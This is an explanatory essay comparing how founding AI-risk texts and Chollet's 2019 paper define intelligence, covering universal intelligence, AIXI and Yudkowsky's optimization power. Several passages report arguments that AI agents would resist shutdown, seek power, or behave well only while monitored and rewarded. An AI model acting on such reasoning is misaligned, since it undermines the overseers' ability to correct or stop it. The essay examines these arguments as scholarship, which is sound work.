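# How the founding AI-risk texts defined intelligence, compared with skill-acquisition efficiency

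## What did the early case for AI risk need a definition of intelligence for?

The classic arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, appeared in a handful of texts between 1965 and 2014. These texts mostly treated a system as intelligent to the degree that it could achieve its goals. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. The two sides also tend to disagree about danger. The early writers held that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be dangerous unless its makers took great care. Chollet had argued in a 2017 essay that the runaway self-improvement they feared was implausible, and on his definition a machine can beat every human at a game without being intelligent.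 The two sides may contradict each other, or they may be using one word for different properties, in which case both could be right. The answer depends on what each author needed the word for.

The oldest of the texts is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician Irving John Good. He wanted to work out how people might design such a machine, and he wrote in his first sentence that human survival depends on building one early. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a general measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine, however unlike a human. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization* and further blog posts that autumn, looked for a way to describe how strongly a mind steers the world towards what it prefers, whatever its inner workings. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with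 harmless goals could still behave harmfully. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asked how intelligence and motivation are related, so as to predict what a very intelligent machine would do, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead wanted to give AI research a target and to let researchers compare AI systems fairly with each other and with people.

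### A machine defined by what it can do

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) opens its analysis of the risk argument with the passage containing this definition. Good defines the machine by its performance and leaves out how it works, how it acquired its abilities, and how much data or engineering that took. A machine would therefore qualify whether its designers had painstakingly built in every ability or it had learned them all quickly.

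Good needed no more than this, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities can therefore design better machines than they can. Good called the result he expected an "intelligence explosion". The inference depends on the word "all", because it would not hold for a machine that outdid people at everything except engineering. Good also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The later authors are largely concerned with whether anyone is justified in assuming this docility.

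### The argument in four steps

Müller and Cannon, who are philosophers and critics of the argument, reconstruct it with two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The first of these packs several claims together. Spread out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI systems can come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
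2. They may do so fast, because a sufficiently intelligent AI can improve AI, and the improved AI is more intelligent still.
3. An AI of any level of intelligence could have goals that humans do not share.
4. Most goals would give a sufficiently intelligent AI reasons to gain power, for instance by acquiring resources and by preventing anyone from switching it off.

If all four claims are true, people could one day face a system that is much better than they are at achieving goals, has goals they do not share, and has reason to stop them from interfering. The conclusion is only that this could happen, which is enough for a serious risk but much weaker than a forecast that it will.

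The word "intelligence" (or "intelligent") occurs in every step, though its role changes. In the step about human limits, it means an amount, and the human amount is the level to exceed. Bostrom's 2014 book accordingly defines superintelligence, in a passage Müller and Cannon quote, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. Like Good's definition, this one is about performance, and Bostrom says explicitly that it leaves open how the intellect works internally.

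In the step about speed, "intelligence" refers both to the property that lets a system improve AI and to the property that the improvement increases. These have to be the same property. If AI research increased some quality other than the one that makes a system good at AI research, one round of improvement would not speed up the next.

The step about goals has a different requirement, that intelligence be separable from what an agent wants. The step about power requires intelligence to be the ability to notice which means would serve an end. These two requirements are hard to state exactly without terms that come mostly from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

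### Agents, rewards and goals

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it acts on and receives information from. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a small game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the guesses are its actions. The environment is the system that tosses the coins and pays out. It sends back an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (a dollar or nothing).

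With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the player's best guess is always "one". If the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability *p*, then "two" wins with probability *p*² and "one" with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so "two" is the better guess when *p* exceeds two thirds.

Legg and Hutter chose a reward signal because they needed a way to tell an agent its goal and could not assume that every agent understands language. People train animals the same way, with treats. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the reward can be given for anything.

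An agent's utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. Utility can differ from reward. In the coin game, a player who prefers to guess wrong can guess "two" each time and be wrong in three rounds out of four. This player understands the coins as well as the ordinary player does and gets what it wants more often, but collects half as much money.

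This is an instance of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, though *Superintelligence* never quite defines the term, as a blog commentary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), points out. An instrumental goal is one that the agent pursues because it serves a final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It would seek working cameras and somewhere to store the tally only because they help it count. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing.

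The companion thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because certain things are useful for almost any purpose. The standard example is staying in operation. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it can't play chess once it is off. Omohundro's 2008 paper had called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom agreed with the substance but disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He notes that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though doing so helps people get many of the things they want.

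The thesis depends on intelligence because, according to Bostrom, a more intelligent agent is, other things being equal, more likely to recognize what would be useful to it. A very unintelligent chess robot might have just as much reason to protect its off switch as a smarter one, but never work that out.

### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

This vocabulary does not yet distinguish an agent that has an ability from one that could acquire it. In the coin game, a program that always guesses "one" plays perfectly with fair coins. Another program counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins seem biased. As long as the coins are fair, the second program will score no better than the first, and may score slightly worse because a run of luck can mislead it. But only the second program will cope if somebody swaps in biased coins, because it can acquire a new skill, while the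 first can only use the one it has.

Psychologists use a similar distinction, which Raymond Cattell introduced. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and abilities a person has built up over time, and fluid intelligence is the general capacity to deal with new problems. An adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but less crystallized intelligence, because they have less experience.

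This distinction is central to Chollet's case. He argues that a person who plays chess well can safely be assumed to be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The same assumption isn't safe for a machine that reached that level without using such an ability. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, got its chess skill from its engineers, so in Chollet's view its play showed their intelligence.

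The distinction between skill and the acquisition of skill already appears in the early texts, and it partly divides them. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, they argue, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while the computer would be useless without a good deal of human help. They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer by considering how long a problem takes to solve. Solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might be enough. They therefore settle on the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows, which sounds a lot like Chollet's definition. Good's definition, by contrast, does not include learning speed, and Bostrom's working sense of the word, "skill at prediction, planning,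 and means-ends reasoning in general", leaves open how the skill was acquired.

### Two ways to judge a definition

Authors also define words for different purposes, and a definition's faults depend on its purpose. Bostrom's definition is stipulative, meaning that he states how he will use the word within one argument. "For our purposes", he writes, intelligence will roughly correspond to the capacity for instrumental reasoning, because this concept matters most for working out what different kinds of systems would do. He leaves aside whether a fully rational being would also have to grasp moral truths. A machine that didn't grasp them could still be very powerful.

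*What is Intelligence?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly adopts his definition as a working one and admits that it is imprecise. The post notes that engineers made steady progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on exactly what would count as one. It favours defining intelligence by performance because people usually care about performance, for instance whether an AI can replace human workers or improve itself without human assistance.

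A stipulated definition of intelligence, like a choice of units, cannot be false, but an argument built on it can still fail. The word may change meaning between premises, as Müller and Cannon say it does in the risk argument. Or the property may be well defined but impossible to build into a system in the required amount.

Chollet's definition is a tool for measurement. He grants that many definitions may be valid in different contexts, and he does not claim that his is the "one true" definition, only that it should be a useful guide for research. The fair objections to it are therefore practical, such as that researchers can't apply it or that it ranks systems badly. Chollet himself makes a practical objection to tests of skill. He argues that a developer can "buy" a high score with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that the score is then weak evidence of the system's ability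 to handle anything new. Legg and Hutter's definition is open to more kinds of objection than Chollet's, because they wanted to capture the concept of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense and also hoped for something that could serve as a practical test. A critic may object that their measure misses what experts mean by intelligence or that nobody can compute it.

A chess program's low score on Chollet's measure does not refute any of Bostrom's premises, because Bostrom was using "intelligence" in a different sense. But defining intelligence as skill at finding means to ends does not show that anyone can build a machine with a great deal of it. If learning new things efficiently turns out to be the only workable route to broad skill, then the risk argument also depends on Chollet's property, as a cause of the skill Bostrom defined, regardless of which one is called intelligence.

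## What does Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure?

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure the intelligence of people, flies and chatbots on one scale, so they first looked for common features in existing definitions of human intelligence. They quote ten, the earliest by Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905. All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most imply some kind of success, and therefore a goal, but don't specify the goal. Most also stress learning or adapting, which would be unnecessary if the individual knew its surroundings completely in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one sentence, which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

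This definition does not mention reasoning, planning or abstract thought, although a statement signed by 52 experts puts such abilities at the centre of intelligence. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, which might include some that humans lack. They also discuss a definition that is not among the ten, the psychologist H. Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity". It prompted them to compare children with adults, and they built the resulting emphasis on learning speed into how they count success.

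### From the sentence to a formula

To express the sentence mathematically, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to score success, which environments to include and how to combine the scores.

Legg and Hutter score success by the total reward an agent collects, but which agent has the higher total can depend on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead from then on. Researchers often handle this by discounting future rewards at a fixed rate, but an agent that discounts by 5% a round effectively plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose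 total reward over the whole future cannot exceed 1. How much early rewards matter compared with late ones then depends on when each environment gives its rewards.

Within that limit, they include every computable environment, meaning one where a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. A game with a fair coin qualifies because a program can calculate the odds, even though no program can predict the tosses.

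There are infinitely many such environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. If simpler environments count for more, agents that favor simple explanations will do better on average, though not every time. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger gives the player $10 for each yes until round 13, then shoots the player for saying yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no in round 13 and survive.

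The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for universal intelligence.
- π is the agent: any rule that turns the history of observations, rewards and actions so far into a next action, or into odds for each possible action.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1.
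- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a tiny program can print it with a loop. A long string of random digits almost never has a description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of Kolmogorov complexity halves an environment's weight in the measure. The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter have to pick a universal computer, which they call the reference machine.

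Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment could be extremely complicated and still pay the full reward whatever the agent did.

### A worked example

Suppose there are just two environments, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with 4 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. Each gives a reward of up to 0.1 per round for ten rounds. A fast learner misses the reward in the first round of A and the first two rounds of B, then plays perfectly. A slow learner eventually plays perfectly too, but misses the reward in five rounds of A and six of B. Three other programs cannot learn, but engineers have programmed them to play perfectly in one or both environments.

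| Agent | Reward in A (weight 1/4) | Reward in B (weight 1/16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.275 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Hard-coded for A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hard-coded for B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0625 |
| Hard-coded for both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3125 |

The two learners end up with the same skill, so their scores differ only by the reward lost while learning. Learning speed therefore affects the score even though the formula has no separate term for it. Legg and Hutter remark that a fast learner could be called "data efficient". How much speed matters depends on the environment. In one of their examples, each possible reward is half the one before, so an agent that misses the first three loses seven eighths of the total. If A and B had given no reward until round 20, both learners would have had time to work everything out, and their scores would be equal.

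The measure doesn't penalize built-in knowledge. The program hard-coded for A scores higher than the slow learner, and the one hard-coded for both scores higher than everything else in the table. A specialist loses points only for the environments it can't handle. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because chess is a complex environment with a small weight and the machine could do nothing else. They rank it below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. But engineers could raise a specialist's score by adding programs for more environments, one at a time. They could never cover every environment, but they wouldn't need to, because beyond some point the remaining ones together carry almost no weight.

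### Whose goal is it?

In this framework, the goal is part of the environment. A maze that rewards reaching the exit and the same maze with a reward for staying in the middle are two different environments, and the agent does not choose between them. An agent with an aim of its own, like the player who prefers to guess the coins wrong, will score badly unless that aim happens to bring in reward.

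Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe the extreme case, an agent that tries to collect as little reward as possible. Minimizing reward perfectly is exactly as hard as maximizing it, because reversing every reward turns one task into the other. The agent with the lowest possible score is therefore as capable as the one with the highest. So universal intelligence measures ability only in agents that try to maximize reward. To assess an agent with a different goal, one would first have to reward it for achieving that goal.

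Legg and Hutter recognise that it is artificial for rewards to come from the environment. The real universe does not supply them, and people judge internally whether something is good or bad. Legg and Hutter say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment. They did not want the agent to control the reward, because a perfect agent could then always give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

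### Computation is free

The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment doesn't change while the agent computes its next action. A program that needed a century for each action would therefore get the same score as one that chose the same actions in a second each.

Several earlier definitions had included efficiency. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that no one would consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent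 than a human just because its brain is smaller.

The rat is a good example, but the argument about superfluity is weak. Even if every real machine has limited resources, two machines may reach the same score using very different amounts of them, and only a definition that counts resource use can distinguish the two. Resource-adjusted variants of the measure do this. Legg and Hutter regard "efficiency of intelligence", the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, as a key goal of AI research, but not as part of intelligence. Efficiency matters a good deal for the risk argument, because a machine that needed a century for each move would not be dangerous.

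### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter derived their measure from AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had already described. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and giving each the weight 2^(−K). After each round it shifts weight towards the environments that made the latest observation and reward likely. It then considers every way the future could unfold after each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the coin game it might start by favouring fair coins, which have a short description, and shift towards biased ones if heads keep coming up. AIXI is defined so that no agent can score higher on the measure, as long as the same reference machine sets the weights for both.

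Nobody can build AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can determine whether a running program will eventually stop. Even if someone could supply the complexities, working through all the possible futures would be infeasible in practice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved the stronger result that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's actions that is sure to settle on the right ones. They did find a limit-computable version that comes within a small margin of optimal, but there is no general way to tell when its guesses have settled.

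In his doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) called the existing attempts to turn such theories into practical methods "a mere shadow" of the originals. He also found a theoretical obstacle, which is that an algorithm that could learn to predict every computable sequence up to some moderate complexity would have to be very complex itself. He thought a practical system would have to be limited to sequences that take limited computing resources to generate.

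A cruder agent, a lookup table, could in principle score nearly as high as AIXI. If later rewards count for less and less, AIXI's first moves determine nearly all of its score, and a gigantic table could store those moves, with an entry for every history the agent might meet. Leike and Hutter proved that such a table can come as close to the maximum score as one likes. Legg and Hutter had already addressed a similar case, the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply. If its score is high, they say, it can solve a huge range of problems, and they "simply do not care" how inefficiently it does so. This position is consistent, but it means that a system with all of its competence built in could have nearly the highest intelligence possible.

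### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes the complexity of every environment, but the increase can't exceed the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. Mathematicians can often ignore a constant like this, but in this formula each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight about a thousandfold. Suppose another machine reverses the complexities in the worked example, so that A now has 4 bits and B has 2. The fast learner then scores about 0.26, the slow learner about 0.13 and the program hard-coded for A about 0.06. The slow learner and the hard-coded program have swapped ranks, although neither behaves differently.

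In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine. They expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the measured intelligence of highly intelligent agents, and they found that the ranking of the simple agents they had examined was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is an unnatural reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any policy can. This can happen with an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The reference machine can be chosen so that this environment has a short enough description to outweigh all the others together. An AIXI that uses this machine for its own expectations will also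 follow the policy, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the policy is poor, this AIXI will score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. It may never discover its mistake, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out whether the punishment is real.

A bad choice of machine does much less harm to a system that only makes predictions. The system receives the next observation whether or not its prediction was right, so the bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors.

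Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they could not identify natural ones to use instead. One earlier attempt tried to identify natural machines by calculating how easily universal machines can imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. One could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale, for different reasons.

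The risk argument probably doesn't need an absolute scale, because it concerns what a machine could do in one particular environment, the real world. But that focus on one environment also makes universal intelligence an awkward measure of the danger. If the shortest description of the real world were 100 bits long, an agent could fail in it completely and lose at most 2^(−100) from its score, which is practically nothing. Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and they wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might already compare well with people. If so, a machine could exceed human intelligence by this measure and still be harmless.

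### What writers on risk took from it

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the last chapter of his thesis to argue that people should take superintelligent machines seriously. He wrote that such a machine would have "immense" implications for humanity, so even a small probability of one arriving in the foreseeable future was reason to start thinking about the consequences. Most of his colleagues doubted they would see truly intelligent machines in their lifetimes, and he described the subject as almost taboo among researchers. He gave the thesis a deliberately provocative title, and in its closing section he asked whether building such machines is a good idea.

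Legg's case that machines could exceed people rests more on physics than on his formula for universal intelligence. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and the wires on a chip are about four million times faster. These figures make it hard to believe that the brain is the most intelligent machine possible, though Legg concedes that designing a better one might be beyond human ability. The formula adds little to this case because it does not give an agent a higher score just for being faster.

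He did use the formula in one of his suggestions for building such a machine, which was to evolve programs artificially and select the survivors by their universal intelligence. The tests would start with trivial problems and gradually add harder ones, but the programs would still have to solve the easy ones. He noted that nobody knew how well this would work. But it would have made the definition a target for research as well as a theoretical scale, and Chollet wanted the same from his definition.

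Legg's warning is about the size of the consequences, and the formula gives no reason to expect a machine with a high score to be kind or hostile. An agent that seeks reward will help or harm people depending on which its environment rewards. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways intelligence might nevertheless make a machine kinder. The machine might treat people well because doing so is to its advantage, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that in a highly intelligent AI none of these is both likely and sufficient unless designers deliberately bring it about. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the paper in an essay on the intelligence explosion to support the claim that a powerful AI whose goals differ from ours could be disastrous.

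In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Lincoln Cannon summarizes a talk in which Fox explained why a superintelligence might stop benefiting from good behaviour. Agents benefit from behaving well because others can monitor, punish and reward them, and people may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. The same difficulty arises for an agent like AIXI, which behaves as its trainers want only while they control the reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) addresses the danger that a reward-seeking agent would take over, and proposes an agent, based partly on AIXI, that would lack this ambition. Like AIXI, the proposed agent is impossible to run in practice, but the paper defends the approach because any analysis of future AI would be "hand-waving" without a well-defined algorithm to examine.

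## What does Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimization measure?

Universal intelligence takes an agent's goal from its environment and ignores how much computation the agent uses. Yudkowsky's definition instead uses the agent's own preferences and takes resources into account. He developed it in the autumn of 2008 on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and summarized intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. He began with optimization, for which he had a unit of measurement.

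### Optimization power in bits

Optimizing, in Yudkowsky's sense, means steering the future towards outcomes that one prefers. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sets out how to put a number on it. List the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and find the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

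optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely outcomes and the agent achieves the 1,000th best. One outcome in a thousand is at least that good, so the agent has exerted about 10 bits of optimization power, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The best outcome would have been about 20 bits. The logarithmic scale keeps the numbers manageable and lets separate achievements be added. An agent that gets 10 bits on each of two unrelated problems has 20 bits, because a random process would do as well on both only about once in a million tries.

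Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle, so its designers must have exerted a great deal of optimization power, even though better cars are possible.

Yudkowsky's measure gives an agent credit for achieving its own goals, whatever they are. The coin-game player who prefers to guess wrong can score well, and so can the reward-minimizing agent that ranks last under universal intelligence.

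The measure uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so it does not show how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post, objects that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this is a property of the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, one bit is enough to find one, and a hundred more bits will gain almost nothing. The reply is right, but it means that many bits need not have large consequences.

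An AI can also do something very difficult and score low on this measure. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next toss. The AI could vaporize the coin, then enclose the sun in solar collectors to power an endless check that the coin is gone, and still exert only about one bit of optimization power.

### Why a specialist does not qualify

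Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Yudkowsky grouped Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver. It had enough optimization power to beat Kasparov at chess, but it could operate only in the one domain its makers had designed it for.

A specialist is also easy to beat from outside its domain. If the rules had let Kasparov beat Deep Blue by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That takes far less optimization than playing chess at his level, but Deep Blue could neither foresee nor resist it. A tiger will chase a person who runs and wait under the tree for one who climbs, but it can't defend itself against poisoned meat. During the 2008 financial crisis, a reader suggested in a comment that opaque mortgage-backed securities were poisoned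 meat for humans. Yudkowsky replied that a person offered a bad security can understand what is going on and fight back, if it occurs to them.

Humans aren't universal optimizers. They are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs, and mathematical theorems rule out a mind that does well in every possible universe. So being cross-domain is a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for measuring it. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, his measure scores one problem at a time, so anyone comparing a mind that is good at many things with one that is superb at a few has to decide how much each problem counts.

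According to Yudkowsky, people can work in so many domains because they learn whole new ones by observation. He also expected an intelligence to cope with things it had never seen before, or with slightly altered rules. This is very close to what Chollet means by generalization. But the phrase "cross-domain optimization" does not require learning. A large enough bundle of specialist programs would also satisfy it, unless "efficient" rules that out.

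### What the result cost

Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should regard lines of code as spent, not produced. Memory and processing power are likewise inputs, so Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. A system that achieves 10 bits of optimization with 10 units of resources scores 1 bit per unit, while one that uses 1,000 units to achieve the same 10 bits scores 0.01.

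Some readers thought it unnecessary to divide optimization power by the resources used, and others thought that optimization power made no sense without that division. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one commenter objected that an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would get the highest score. Another answered that the measure applies to outcomes a system actually achieves, so a search that needs ten years achieves nothing if someone is going to smash the machine in one. Optimization power therefore already accounts for slowness to some extent, but it is still the same for two systems that both finish in time using very different amounts of resources.

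Yudkowsky's main example of inefficiency is evolution. It is cross-domain, since it can exploit any chain of cause and effect that affects reproduction, and it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it has to run millions of real experiments, while a human engineer can reject most designs without building them. So he calls evolution "unbelievably stupid" by human standards, even though people can't yet build a butterfly. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argues that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things far superior to anything in biology. No one can run that test, but it shows that he compares designers by what they would produce with the same resources.

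Yudkowsky judged a maker's abilities separately from those of the thing it makes, so in his view evolution could be stupid and still produce human beings. He answered the objection that it couldn't by pointing out that Deep Blue's programmers were not superhuman chess players. In an exchange with Legg in the comments on his September post, he said that the right comparison was between Kasparov and Deep Blue itself, and that the machine was the more powerful optimizer. Its programmers had done a fixed amount of work, after which they could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Yudkowsky credits Deep Blue with power at chess, while Chollet denies that it is intelligent. The two views are compatible, because the machine will beat its opponents whether or not it deserves the credit.

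### Prior optimization and priors

Yudkowsky suggested in a single sentence that, instead of dividing by resources, one might measure "the degree of prior cognitive optimization required to achieve the same result" with equal or fewer resources. Readers on LessWrong, the site that now hosts the posts, later summarized this as dividing by the optimization that had already gone into the system. On that reading, a program that engineers had tuned for years would score lower than one that did equally well with little design work. The bundle of specialists would score badly because somebody had to design each one.

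The sentence does not mention division, however. Read literally, it implies almost the opposite, that a system is more intelligent the more design work it would take to match its results while using the same resources to run. Suppose two programs each achieve 10 bits with 10 units of resources, but one took 100 hours to design and the other took 10. Dividing by design work makes the second program ten times as intelligent, but on the literal reading they are equal, because matching either takes the same minimum of design work. A third program that achieved 10 bits with one unit would probably rank above both, since it would be harder to design. The literal reading fits *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* better, because there Yudkowsky counts it in a mind's favour that the mind is itself highly optimized.

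Dividing by prior optimization resembles Chollet's control for priors, because both give a system less credit for abilities that someone built into it. But Chollet controls for what the system already knows about a task, whereas prior optimization covers all the work of making the system, including work on its general ability to learn. If researchers needed thirty years to devise a learning algorithm that contained no knowledge of any particular task, dividing by prior optimization would penalize it heavily, but Chollet's measure would hardly penalize it. The literal reading has no such control, so built-in knowledge could even raise a system's score by making its results harder to match.

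Chollet also accounts for experience, such as the number of games a program plays before it becomes good, which Yudkowsky does not single out. In a reply to a commenter, Yudkowsky listed the resources he meant as time, processing power, memory, and sensory and motor resources. A program's training data could perhaps count as a sensory resource, and the training as prior optimization, but he doesn't say so.

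### Which outcomes count, and against what baseline?

The 10 bits in the first example depended on treating a million outcomes as equally likely. Outcomes in the real world don't come in countable units, so someone has to decide how much weight each range of outcomes gets. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, makes this choice explicit with a default distribution, which can represent what one would expect if the agent did nothing. The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a machine's goal is rain, in a place where it rains on 99 days out of 100. Each rainy day is worth one bit if rain and no rain have equal weight, but only about 0.015 bits if the weights match the local weather.

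A different problem, which Legg raised in the comments on the September post, is that a small target is not necessarily hard to find. If an enormous space slopes smoothly towards its best point, even a crude program can find that point by always moving uphill. If the space is irregular or misleading, a much larger target may be practically impossible to find. Another commenter gave two tasks as an example. In the first, a program must output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, but a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the ten million bits must form a music file that sounds good. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits of optimization, even though the task is much harder.

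Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. For a mind that could only guess blindly and learn whether each guess was right, it would be the harder task. He therefore distinguished between how hard a problem feels, how much optimization power it takes to solve, and how intelligent the solver is. Legg was not persuaded. Yudkowsky had presented the measure as a way to quantify the power of a mind, but Legg pointed out that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

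The reply defends the definition's consistency, but Legg's objection still holds for any single problem, because a score in bits describes the result and gives little information about the ability behind it. Testing a system on many unfamiliar problems would help, since the program that repeats one bit would fail nearly all of them. The definition therefore relies largely on its "cross-domain" requirement to distinguish ability from a good result on one problem.

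### What did the agent want?

Scoring an agent by its own preferences requires knowing them, and usually the only evidence is its behaviour. Hanson pointed out that almost any behaviour could be the successful pursuit of some preference. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, one could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and exerted 30 bits of optimization to get it.

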